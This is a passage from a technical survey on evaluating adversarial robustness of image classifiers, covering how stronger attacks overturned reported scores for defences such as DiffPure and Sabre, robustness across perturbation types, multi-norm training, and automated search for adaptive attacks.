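| Neural ODE layer (SODEF) | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| HD | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversaries | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Closed-loop control (budget 2/255) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
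| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Latent-distribution training (ATLD+) | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Score-based purification (ADP) | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

(The designers of closed-loop control had reported 50%. The 34.5% comes from Croce and colleagues' attempt to repeat the original test on a network they trained themselves.)

Every reported score was too high. The first five defences in the table used classifiers that were already robust, and they left robust accuracy unchanged or lowered it by between 1 and 5.5 points. Most of these tests used 1,000 images, so a loss of a point or two is weak evidence that a defence does harm, but none of the five showed signs of helping. Three of the other four added less than 6 points. The fourth, ADP, added much more, but its 33.7% is still well below the 44% of the original network from Mądry and colleagues.

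Several defences had inflated scores because their designers ran AutoAttack on the underlying classifier and then tested the full defence on the resulting images. AutoAttack's standard code returns the original image whenever the attack fails or the classifier was already wrong. SODEF's classifier, a TRADES network, resists attack on about 54% of images and misclassifies about 15% before any attack, so roughly seven in ten of the test images were unmodified. When Croce and colleagues repeated this test, SODEF scored 60.9%. Its score fell to 52.2% when they submitted altered images even where the attack on the classifier had failed.

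The anti-adversaries defence cannot make a classifier more robust, even in principle, because it changes each image to raise the classifier's confidence in the label it already prefers, and so cannot correct a wrong label. It can only flatten the loss and hinder attacks that rely on the classifier's scores. Croce and colleagues tested it with RayS, an attack that uses only the final label, and measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the defence. Adversarial examples computed on the classifier alone lowered both figures to 63.7%.

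Self-supervised purification cleans an image by taking five gradient steps at each of eleven strengths and keeping the result with the lowest loss. Breaking it needed a less obvious attack than standard BPDA, which uses only the gradient at the final cleaned image. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at the final and intermediate images, which pushed the whole path towards a wrong label. After 1,000 attack steps, accuracy had fallen from the reported 51% to 3.7%.

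Croce and colleagues also tested AID-purifier on SVHN at a perturbation budget of 12/255, where its designers had reported a 27-point gain in robust accuracy. The classifier alone had a robust accuracy of 10.5%. With the purifier, accuracy was 62.0% on adversarial examples computed on the classifier, 29.1% under a direct attack with BPDA, and 25.0% after 1,000 steps and ten restarts. The purifier did improve this classifier, but the classifier was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% with ordinary adversarial training and no purifier.

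### DiffPure

Diffusion models, which supplied extra images for adversarial training, can also clean an image before classification. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a defence called DiffPure that works like this:

1. Add random noise to the image: x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where ε is standard normal noise. The setting t\* runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise), and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t\* rises.
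2. Run the diffusion model from t\* back to 0. Each step removes some of the noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t\* to 0.1 for the ℓ∞ tests. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, five times the attacker's limit of 8. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's changes, and the model is then meant to restore a normal picture.

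Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. Enough noise would make the distributions almost identical, but it would also erase the subject of the picture. The theorem doesn't establish that the distributions are close enough at t\* = 0.1 to protect the classifier, so the evidence that DiffPure works has to come from testing it against attacks.

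Those attacks needed a gradient for the whole denoising process, which would have taken too much memory to compute directly. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation that retraces the process from the clean image to the noisy one and computes the gradient along the way, so the intermediate steps don't have to be stored. The gradient is exact in theory, but the numerical solver makes small errors, and the retraced path can drift from the real one.

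DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier reached 70.64% accuracy on 512 test images under AutoAttack with EOT over 20 samples. This was 5.4 points higher than the best WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained without extra data. DiffPure's classifier was not trained on adversarial examples, so the method also seemed to remove the need for adversarial training.

### A better gradient for DiffPure

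Lee and Kim doubted the adjoint method, so they replaced it with what they call a surrogate process, a copy of the defence that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker can backpropagate through a five-step copy, for example, and then submit the finished image to the real defence. The gradient is approximate, but unlike the adjoint method, it doesn't depend on retracing the denoising path.

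The next table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, always with a WideResNet-28-10. Nie and colleagues reported the 81.40% and 70.64% figures, and Lee and Kim reported the other three.

| Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Gradient attack with EOT | 81.40% |
| Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Adjoint | PGD with EOT | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
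| Surrogate | PGD with EOT | 46.84% |

Switching to the surrogate gradient lowered accuracy under PGD with EOT by 27.5 points. The choice of attack also mattered, since accuracy with the surrogate gradient was almost 64% under AutoAttack, 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim averaged their results over five runs and did not count the worst one, so the whole drop from 70.64% to 46.84% is due to a better attack.

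With a larger classifier, a WideResNet-70-16, Nie and colleagues reported 71.29% accuracy under attack, and Lee and Kim measured 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024), using a later attack that builds on both earlier ones, reports 45.83%.

BPDA did especially badly against diffusion purifiers because it assumes that a purifier returns almost the same image it receives. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how several purifiers change unattacked images. The assumption is nearly correct for blurring and JPEG compression, but it fails for diffusion purifiers, which make large, structured changes even to clean images. The comparison also suggests that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths the attacker's changes.

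Lee and Kim found similar errors for other purifiers whose evaluations had relied on BPDA. GDMP, another diffusion defence, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to 0%. They measured 33.48% for ADP, close to the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues had measured with a different attack. GDMP steers the cleaned image back towards the input to preserve its subject. This steering made no difference under BPDA, but under the better attack it lowered accuracy from 38.44% to 24.06%, presumably because it brings back some of the attacker's changes.

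Nie and colleagues also reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite with their attack. One adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 69.03% alone and 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier, which fell to 52.97% when Lee and Kim doubled the number of noising steps. The purifier may be moving images away from the kind the network learned to handle.

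Randomness probably explains part of DiffPure's original score. Nie and colleagues also tested a version that adds no fresh noise while removing the noise, and it scored only 39.86% under AutoAttack, 31 points below the full defence. They took this as evidence that randomness makes the defence more robust. Under Lee and Kim's attack, however, the full defence scored only 7 points above that figure. The comparison is rough, since a better attack might also lower the less random version's score, but much of the apparent benefit came from how hard a random process is to attack.

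Lee and Kim then designed their own purifier, which repeats the noising and denoising eight times with gradually more noise and averages ten runs. It scored 55.82% with the smaller classifier under the attack that reduced DiffPure to 46.84%. They also tested it on SVHN:

| SVHN, 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 97.85% | 34.30% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 95.55% | 49.65% |
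| Best adversarially trained network in the comparison | 94.15% | 60.90% |

The adversarially trained network was tested against AutoAttack and the purifiers against PGD with EOT, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But adversarial training leads by 11 points on SVHN and also leads on CIFAR-10, with much less computation per image. Lee and Kim's purifier has been scrutinised less than DiffPure, and its 88.40% under BPDA is another example of how misleading that attack can be for purifiers.

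### One attempt or many?

A randomised defence may label the same image correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Most early evaluations cleaned each finished adversarial image once and recorded whether the classifier was right. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that this understates the risk, because an attacker can submit the same image again. They count an image as robust only if the classifier is right on all N attempts (usually ten).

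Two defences with the same score on a single attempt can perform very differently over repeated attempts. A defence that always classifies the same 46% of attacked images correctly will still score 46% after ten attempts. One that has an independent 46% chance of being right about each image on each attempt will classify only about 0.04% of them correctly all ten times.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, adopted the repeated scoring and also found errors in how earlier attacks computed the gradient. Many of these attacks used checkpointing, which stores only the image after each step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. The recomputed step must match the original exactly, but in code using one common library, rounding could make the denoising network run at slightly different diffusion times in the two passes. Some attacks also ignored the gradient through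 GDMP-style steering, and most averaged too few random samples because they ran them one at a time. Kassis and colleagues ran the samples in parallel, which allowed up to 128 per gradient on CIFAR-10.

Kassis and colleagues report that robust accuracy falls below 17.19% with corrected gradients and repeated scoring. Because both changed, we can't attribute the whole difference from Lee and Kim's 46.84% to a better attack. Some of it probably is, since they say that AutoAttack with corrected gradients clearly beats earlier attacks even when the defence gets only one attempt per image. For DiffPure with the smaller classifier, then, a better attack accounts for at least the first 24 points of the total drop, and the rest reflects a mixture of better attack and repeated scoring.

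Repeated scoring also lowers accuracy on unattacked images. DiffPure classifies about 89% of clean images correctly on one attempt. If its errors were independent across attempts, it would classify only 31% correctly ten times in a row. The true figure is higher because some images are consistently harder than others, but accuracy under attack over ten attempts should still be reported alongside clean accuracy over ten attempts.

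How to count a successful attack depends on how many tries the system allows. A login page might block an attacker after ten failures, but someone testing messages against a spam filter may be able to try thousands of times. The 2018 study of image resizing counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. A defence can look nearly perfect under that rule and useless if a single error counts as success, and a robust accuracy figure alone doesn't show which rule was used.

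Researchers also disagree about how to attack these defences. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, on the grounds that poor gradients, memory limits and randomness made existing attacks fail. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over every random run produces an ineffective compromise, so their attack concentrates on the runs that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues found that both specialised attacks did worse than a standard attack with the correct gradient. They offer a proof that such an attack works by steering the denoising network itself towards images the classifier gets wrong. The proof describes what the attack optimises, but only experiments can show whether a change of 8/255 is enough for it to succeed.

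Defenders can respond by cleaning an image many times and returning the most common label. Kassis and colleagues propose this defence and find that it restores some robustness against attacks with a fixed budget. They then reduce its accuracy to about 0% with smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels. *TARO* (2026) repeats this kind of attack on CIFAR-10 and also measures 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure, while reporting that its own purifier holds up much better. The attack limits visible change, as measured by a model of human perception, instead of using the usual ℓ∞ budget, so its success is a serious problem for diffusion purification in practice but doesn't refute a robustness claim made at 8/255.

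### Ensemble everything everywhere

Diffusion purification takes many steps, but a defence can run in a single pass through the network and still be hard to attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, introduced the multi-resolution defence that had done so well under AutoAttack. Small classifiers attached to many of the network's layers each produce logits, and the defence combines them with a rule called CrossMax:

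1. In each layer, subtract the highest logit from all the others, so that the layer's favourite class has 0.
2. For each class, subtract its highest value across the layers.
3. For each class, return the k-th highest value across the layers. The released code uses the third highest.

Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" the logits (5, 3), (4, 1) and (2, 9). A plain average puts "dog" ahead, 4.3 to 3.7, because the third layer's logit for "dog" is so high. After the first step, the pairs become (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−7, 0). The second step changes nothing here. Taking the second-highest value for each class then gives 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so "cat" wins even if an attacker has badly fooled the third layer.

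This helps when an attack misleads only one layer, but it makes the gradient less informative. The −2 for "dog" comes from the first layer, so the gradient doesn't show how close the second layer is to changing its prediction. As the image changes, the score can suddenly start coming from a different layer. This is a plausible reason why CrossMax masked the gradient, and replacing it with a plain average lowered accuracy more than any other step in Zhang and colleagues' attack.

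Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and more with it. They also showed that an attack could start from a blank image and, with no limit on the changes, produce the features of a cat when aimed at the class "cat", which suggested that the gradients were useful. But this test allows far larger changes than the benchmark's limit of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss close to an image and found sharp spikes that would trap a gradient attack. The spikes disappeared when the randomness was switched off.

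The 72% came from larger models whose weights and training code were not public. Zhang and colleagues trained their own models with the official code, so their starting score under AutoAttack was 61.8%, in line with the figures in the project's repository. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, their attacks lowered accuracy from 47.9% to 13.6%. They averaged each score over ten runs of the random defence, so the drop did not come from counting repeated attempts.

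The roughly 11% accuracy that remained on CIFAR-10 is more than the zero expected from an undefended network, but far less than adversarial training provides. Nobody has directly tested the larger models or their adversarially trained versions in this way. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error that Fort found in their first attack and still concluded that the claimed robustness was much too high. They think the method may be more useful for interpreting models and generating images than as a defence.

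### Sabre

Sabre, a defence published at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, processes an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers claimed that at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the best attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% of the time against the best earlier defence. Carlini broke four successive versions of the code, as he describes in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

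Sabre's published results already contained impossible numbers. The defence kept about 93% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image grey. On a speech dataset, its accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.40% under seven steps of PGD. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it a standard checklist and screenshots of the paper.

Sabre's reported robustness came from a bug in its evaluation. The paper describes the defence as fully differentiable, but its tests wrapped the processing step in BPDA, which replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier normally keeps at least 40% accuracy under attack, so either the processing step destroyed that robustness or this classifier never had it.

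By Carlini's account, the designers accepted this result and then released three revisions:

| Version | What had changed | Carlini's attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| Second | Rounds the input to one decimal place | Add BPDA around the rounding | 0% |
| Third | Rounds to eight levels inside the network | Skip the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
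| Fourth | No rounding | Reverse the direction of each PGD step | 4% |

In the second version, a faulty formula for smooth rounding gave a gradient with the wrong sign almost everywhere, so PGD moved away from the adversarial examples. The designers hadn't released a CIFAR-10 network, so Carlini had trained one for this test. They replied that the fix was incomplete for CIFAR-10 and supplied their own network with the third version. That version's rounding made the gradient exactly zero, and the defence appeared to keep 90% accuracy until Carlini left the rounding out of the attack. He put it back for the final test.

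The designers gave conflicting explanations of the rounding. They first told Carlini that it was part of the original defence and that they had accidentally left it out of the code. When they removed it in the fourth version, they said that this version matched the original experiments. Carlini doubts this, because the fourth version scored 100% under the original PGD attack, whereas the paper had reported 93%. A score that rises to 100% under attack suggests that PGD is moving in the wrong direction, so he negated the step size. Accuracy dropped to 4%, below random guessing.

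## Do the gains extend to larger or different perturbations?

The best score on RobustBench, 73.71%, applies only to changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. Even if that figure is accurate, the same network may do badly against larger changes, or against small changes of another kind. Networks whose scores have held up within the usual limit often lose most of their accuracy against larger or different changes.

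### Larger budgets

Robust accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. For networks like the one from Mądry and colleagues, accuracy drops from 87% with no attack to over 70% at a budget of 0.015 and about 47% at 0.031. Training for a larger budget only partly makes up for this. The networks that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for 16/255 were only 33% accurate at that budget.

Accuracy must eventually fall to chance level or below. Take a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck whose colour values differ by at most 200 levels. The image halfway between them is within 100 levels of both, and a classifier can give it only one label. At a budget of 100/255, it therefore can't be robust on both pictures. At half the full range, the same goes for every pair of images from different classes, so only one class can still count as robust and accuracy can't exceed 10%. With no limit on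 the changes, it normally falls to zero. (Long before this point, some attacked images no longer show what their labels say.)

### Changing a few values a lot

The ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of all the changes, Σ|δᵢ|. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, shifting all 3,072 of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ1 distance of about 96. A common ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, an eighth of that. But the attacker can use it all on a few values, for example by changing twelve of them from 0 to 1.

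In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) attacked five networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, using two versions of Auto-PGD on 1,000 test images.

| Network | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.9% | 59.4% | 5.0% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.6% | 63.7% | 8.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra images (2019) | 59.1% | 65.7% | 8.0% |
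| WideResNet-28-10, extra images (2020) | 62.9% | 67.2% | 10.8% |
| WideResNet-70-16, extra images (2020) | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |

The last network is 14.7 points ahead of the first under the ℓ∞ attack, but only 7.5 points ahead under ℓ2 and 3.1 under ℓ1. More images and larger networks made these classifiers much more robust to the attack they were trained against, but hardly more robust to ℓ1 attacks.

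SVHN results are worse still. In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) used a smaller ℓ1 budget of 7.84. Their ℓ∞-trained network kept 46.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 30.2% under ℓ2 and 8.2% under ℓ1. Training on extra unlabelled images gave the best ℓ∞ accuracy, 60.9%, but only 3.5% under ℓ1, which was lower than the 9.4% an undefended network scored under the same ℓ1 attacks.

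### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that on a simple artificial task no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature is either +1 or −1 and usually matches the label.
- Many weak features each lean slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000, with an average of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single one predicts the label correctly 51% of the time, but their sum does so 98% of the time.

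An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature so that they all lean towards the wrong label. It can't reverse the strong feature, which would take a change of 2. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but it can change the sum of the weak features, typically about 200, by only 2.

A positive example after the ℓ∞ attack has exactly the same distribution as a negative example after the ℓ1 attack. In both, the strong feature usually points to +1 and the weak ones lean towards −1. A classifier that does well on one must therefore do badly on the other, so its average accuracy over the two attacks can't exceed 50%, the same as guessing.

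Photographs are much more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that the proof covers them. But Croce and Hein found a strong conflict on CIFAR-10. When they trained the WideResNet-70-16 from the table against ℓ1 attacks for three more passes through the training images, its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%.

### Small rotations and shifts

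Rotating a picture slightly leaves it looking almost the same to a person but can change many colour values by far more than 8/255. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate each CIFAR-10 image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels in each direction. They tried every combination of 31 angles and 25 shifts, or 775 per image.

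The worst combination reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 92.62% to 2.80%, and an ℓ∞-trained network's from 80.21% to 6.02%. Lost edge pixels don't explain the drop, because an ordinary network's accuracy still fell to 6.55% when it was trained and tested on images with a wide black border.

A gradient attack would have greatly overstated the ℓ∞-trained network's robustness. Accuracy was still 33.24% after 200 gradient steps on the angle and shift, but picking the worst of ten random combinations lowered it to 19.38%. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss has many local maxima as the angle and shift vary, so a gradient attack easily gets stuck. PGD's success within an ℓ∞ budget therefore doesn't show how well it works on rotations, even when the network has no unusual component that masks its gradients.

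Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised accuracy against the full search to 69.17%, so this weakness is at least partly due to what the network had trained on.

### Training against several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to extend adversarial training to several kinds of attack. Write Lₚ for the highest loss an attack can reach within the budget for distance p. The two objectives are:

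- maximum: minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over p of Lₚ ];
- average: minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ mean over p of Lₚ ].

If three attacks on an image produce losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, the maximum objective trains only on the loss of 2.0, while the average objective trains on the mean, 0.9. Both require running all three attacks on every image, so training takes about three times as long as with one attack.

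*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) combines the attacks into one, called MSD. At each iteration, MSD computes an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 step and keeps whichever raises the loss most. A method from Madaan and colleagues, which takes less computation, picks one kind of attack at random for each batch of images.

The usual score for these networks is union accuracy, which counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every kind of attack. Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method, using the same budgets as before:

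| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| Average | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Maximum | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| Random choice | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
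| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 in turn (E-AT) | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

A network trained with the maximum objective is 2.4 points less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks, 2.7 under ℓ2 and 10.9 under ℓ1 than a network trained for that attack alone. But its union accuracy is twice that of the best of the three specialised networks.

E-AT, Croce and Hein's own method, trains on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks but not ℓ2 attacks, because robustness to the first two should also give robustness to the third. If a linear classifier gives the same label after two different changes, it also gives that label after any weighted average of the two. The weighted averages of all permitted ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes include every change with an ℓ2 length of up to about 0.6, which covers the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This argument holds only approximately for neural networks, but E-AT's 66.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks suggests that it works well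 enough. Each pass through the training images takes about as long as in ordinary ℓ∞ training.

Three passes of E-AT also adapted the large WideResNet-70-16, raising its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% but lowering its ℓ∞ accuracy by 11.3 points. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, report up to 53.3% from a similar procedure. For images that the network still classifies correctly under an ℓ∞ attack, their loss pushes the network's predictions under ℓ1 towards those under ℓ∞. This is meant to preserve ℓ∞ robustness as the network learns to resist ℓ1 attacks. Trained from scratch, their ResNet-18 reached 44.6%, hardly more than the 44.0% from the maximum objective, so the 53.3% depends heavily on starting from a strong network.

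On SVHN, Madaan and colleagues reached a union accuracy of 34.2%, or 43.8% with extra unlabelled images. Their method picks attacks at random, adds learned noise to the training images, and penalises the network when its predictions differ between the clean, noisy and attacked versions of an image. MSD reached 34.1%, but its clean accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 92.6% for Madaan and colleagues' method. They used older ℓ1 attacks, which Croce and Hein consider weaker than the current standard. Stronger ℓ1 attacks would probably not lower the 34.2% much, because the network's ℓ∞ accuracy was also 34.2% and its ℓ1 accuracy was 71.3%.

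Much less robustness has been proven. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) reports a certified union accuracy of 16.8% for a CIFAR-10 network trained with a maximum objective, with an ℓ1 budget of only 1.

### Masking and mixed attacks

A network's gradients can be useful to an attacker under one norm but masked under another. Tramèr and Boneh found this in a handwritten-digit classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Its first layer ignores pixel values below about 0.3, the largest perturbation it was trained against. Most pixels in these images are black, so the gradient doesn't help an ℓ1 attacker find which ones to brighten past 0.3. The network kept 66.9% accuracy under a gradient-based ℓ1 attack, but 15.0% under one that used only its predicted labels.

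Their ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network shows no such sign. The gradient attack left it with 19.4% accuracy and the label-only attack with 52.7%, so the low ℓ1 scores on CIFAR-10 don't come from a weakness that only unusual attacks find.

Union accuracy also assumes that the attacker uses one kind of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who mixes them, for example by using half the permitted rotation and shift together with half the ℓ∞ budget. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds of attack scored 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes made less difference, lowering a similar network from 61.1% to 58.0%. (These tests used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.)

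### Attacks that were not part of training

Some researchers want a measure of distance between images that reflects what people notice. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares the values two images produce inside a neural network. It introduces attacks that stay within an LPIPS limit and a form of adversarial training, PAT, that uses these attacks. PAT is meant to help a network also resist other changes that people can't see.

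Croce and Hein tested this with eight attacks that none of their networks had trained against. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for four networks.

| Attack | Undefended | ℓ∞-trained | PAT | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (ℓ0) | 0.1% | 7.3% | 23.3% | 39.5% |
| Patch | 8.1% | 21.6% | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| Frame around the image | 2.6% | 26.2% | 21.7% | 30.5% |
| Fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 53.5% | 34.8% |
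| Snow | 3.9% | 35.9% | 25.6% | 33.4% |
| Gabor noise (striped patterns) | 35.0% | 52.5% | 41.8% | 50.2% |
| Elastic distortion | 0.2% | 59.4% | 53.5% | 58.6% |
| Changes to the JPEG encoding | 0.0% | 5.1% | 13.7% | 38.7% |
| Worst of the eight | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% | 15.9% |

ℓ∞ training helped against seven of the eight attacks, and against elastic distortion it helped a great deal. But it made the network more vulnerable to fog, and only 2% of images survived all eight attacks. PAT and E-AT did better on that measure, although 15.9% is still low. (PAT's network had a different design, so training may not account for all of its differences from the other two.)

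The reliability of a perceptual limit also depends on the network that measures it. *R-LPIPS* (2023) replaces LPIPS with a version meant to be harder to fool. The PAT network was fairly robust to attacks limited by the original measure but highly vulnerable to attacks limited by the new one. Part of the difference could be because the new limit allows larger changes, since the same number on the two scales needn't mean equally visible changes.

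### Should a threat model be narrow?

Carlini and colleagues defend precise limits, without which two teams could disagree indefinitely about whether an attack was fair. Tramèr and Boneh add that it is somewhat unfair to say an ℓ∞-trained network has overfit when it fails under ℓ1, since it does what its designers trained it to do. *RobustBench* also defends clearly defined threat models as a way to find out which training ideas work, but warns that a good result doesn't guarantee safety in deployment.

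In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) argue that attackers are unlikely to limit themselves to small ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 changes or to keep using the same method, so benchmarks should include attacks that the defence was not trained against. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to such attacks on ImageNet. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) applies a similar idea in a leaderboard that covers many kinds of attack.

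The CIFAR-10 results support Kang and colleagues on how little a user can infer about robustness to one type of perturbation from a score on another. Among the five networks in Croce and Hein's first table, ℓ∞ accuracy barely predicts ℓ1 accuracy.

But a broader benchmark still needs precise limits. E-AT's 15.9% depends on the maximum fog thickness and the patch size, and there is no agreed way to set either. Publishing an attack also lets designers train against it. When Madaan and colleagues added rotations and shifts to their training, accuracy under that attack rose from 52.4% to 68.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.0% to 83.0% on SVHN. These gains are useful, but the higher scores no longer measure how the networks cope with an unforeseen attack.

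## Can a program find the adaptive attack?

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. But their own attacks needed only known techniques. If choosing and combining known techniques is enough, a program might find the attack by trying many combinations and measuring which works best. Researchers have since built programs that do this, and have tested whether language models can write the attack code.

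### Searching through known techniques

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a program called Adaptive AutoAttack. It needs the defence's code but no information about how the network was trained. For each defence, it chooses from three lists:

- **Attacks.** There are eight, including FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and Square Attack, with settings such as the number of steps and the number of random draws per gradient.
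- **Changes to the network.** The program can delete any layer whose input and output have the same shape, or use BPDA to replace the layer's gradient.
- **Losses.** These include cross-entropy and DLR, aimed at any wrong class or at a particular one. Another option matches the logits of a normal image from a different class, which is how Tramèr and colleagues broke The Odds are Odd.

An expert using BPDA would design a substitute for the layer by hand. The program instead tries the identity function and two small networks that it trains to imitate the layer. On a thermometer-encoded network, the same 50-step attack reduced accuracy to 18.5% with the identity and to 3.7% with the larger of the two small networks. For JPEG compression, the identity usually worked best.

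The search runs like this:

1. Attack the defence with Auto-PGD and cross-entropy under each possible change to the network, and keep the change that helps most.
2. Try 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on 100 images. A statistical model uses the results so far to suggest the next combination.
3. Keep the best 16 and test them on 200 images, then keep the best four and test them on 400.
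4. Add the winner to the final attack, set aside the images it breaks, and search again for an attack on the rest. The standard version stops after three attacks.

The first round runs 11,200 single-image attacks, whereas testing all 64 combinations on the full CIFAR-10 test set would take 640,000. The program computes adversarial examples on the altered network but counts them only if they also fool the original defence.

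### How well the search did

Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 CIFAR-10 models and no SVHN models. For a fair comparison, they added BPDA to AutoAttack. On ten of the models, the program still lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack. The table shows some of the results.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Best attack designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
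| Adversarial training with extra images (Carmon and colleagues) | 59.53% | 59.51% | – |
| Detector from Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | 15.27% | 5.24% | – |

On five leading adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the search never beat AutoAttack by more than 0.08 points. This supports the view that such networks leave little for an adaptive attack to exploit. But it is weak evidence that their scores are close to the true values, since the program can only use the techniques in its lists.

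The last defence in the table puts two components around an existing network, one of which, reverse sigmoid, obscures the gradient. The search automatically removed that layer and reached 5.24%, almost the same as the 5.15% that AutoAttack measured for the network without either component, so the defence added no robustness.

With eight attacks, the search reduced the detector's accuracy to 26.87%, lower than the detector's designers had managed. Their adaptive attack left 36.9%, or 31.6% when they combined it with black-box attacks. With only three attacks, the search left 39.54%. It had no access to the main technique in the designers' attack, but it found a loss that served much the same purpose.

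For k-Winners-Take-All, Yao and colleagues deliberately removed the kind of attack that was known to work, and the program found a substitute that was nearly as good. On another k-Winners-Take-All network, at a budget of 4/255, the program only reduced accuracy to 63.56% under its usual time limit of at most three seconds per image and attack. Raising the limit to 30 seconds reduced accuracy to 17.70%. The final attack then took 38 hours, compared with under three for AutoAttack, so the network would have looked robust to an evaluator with less time.

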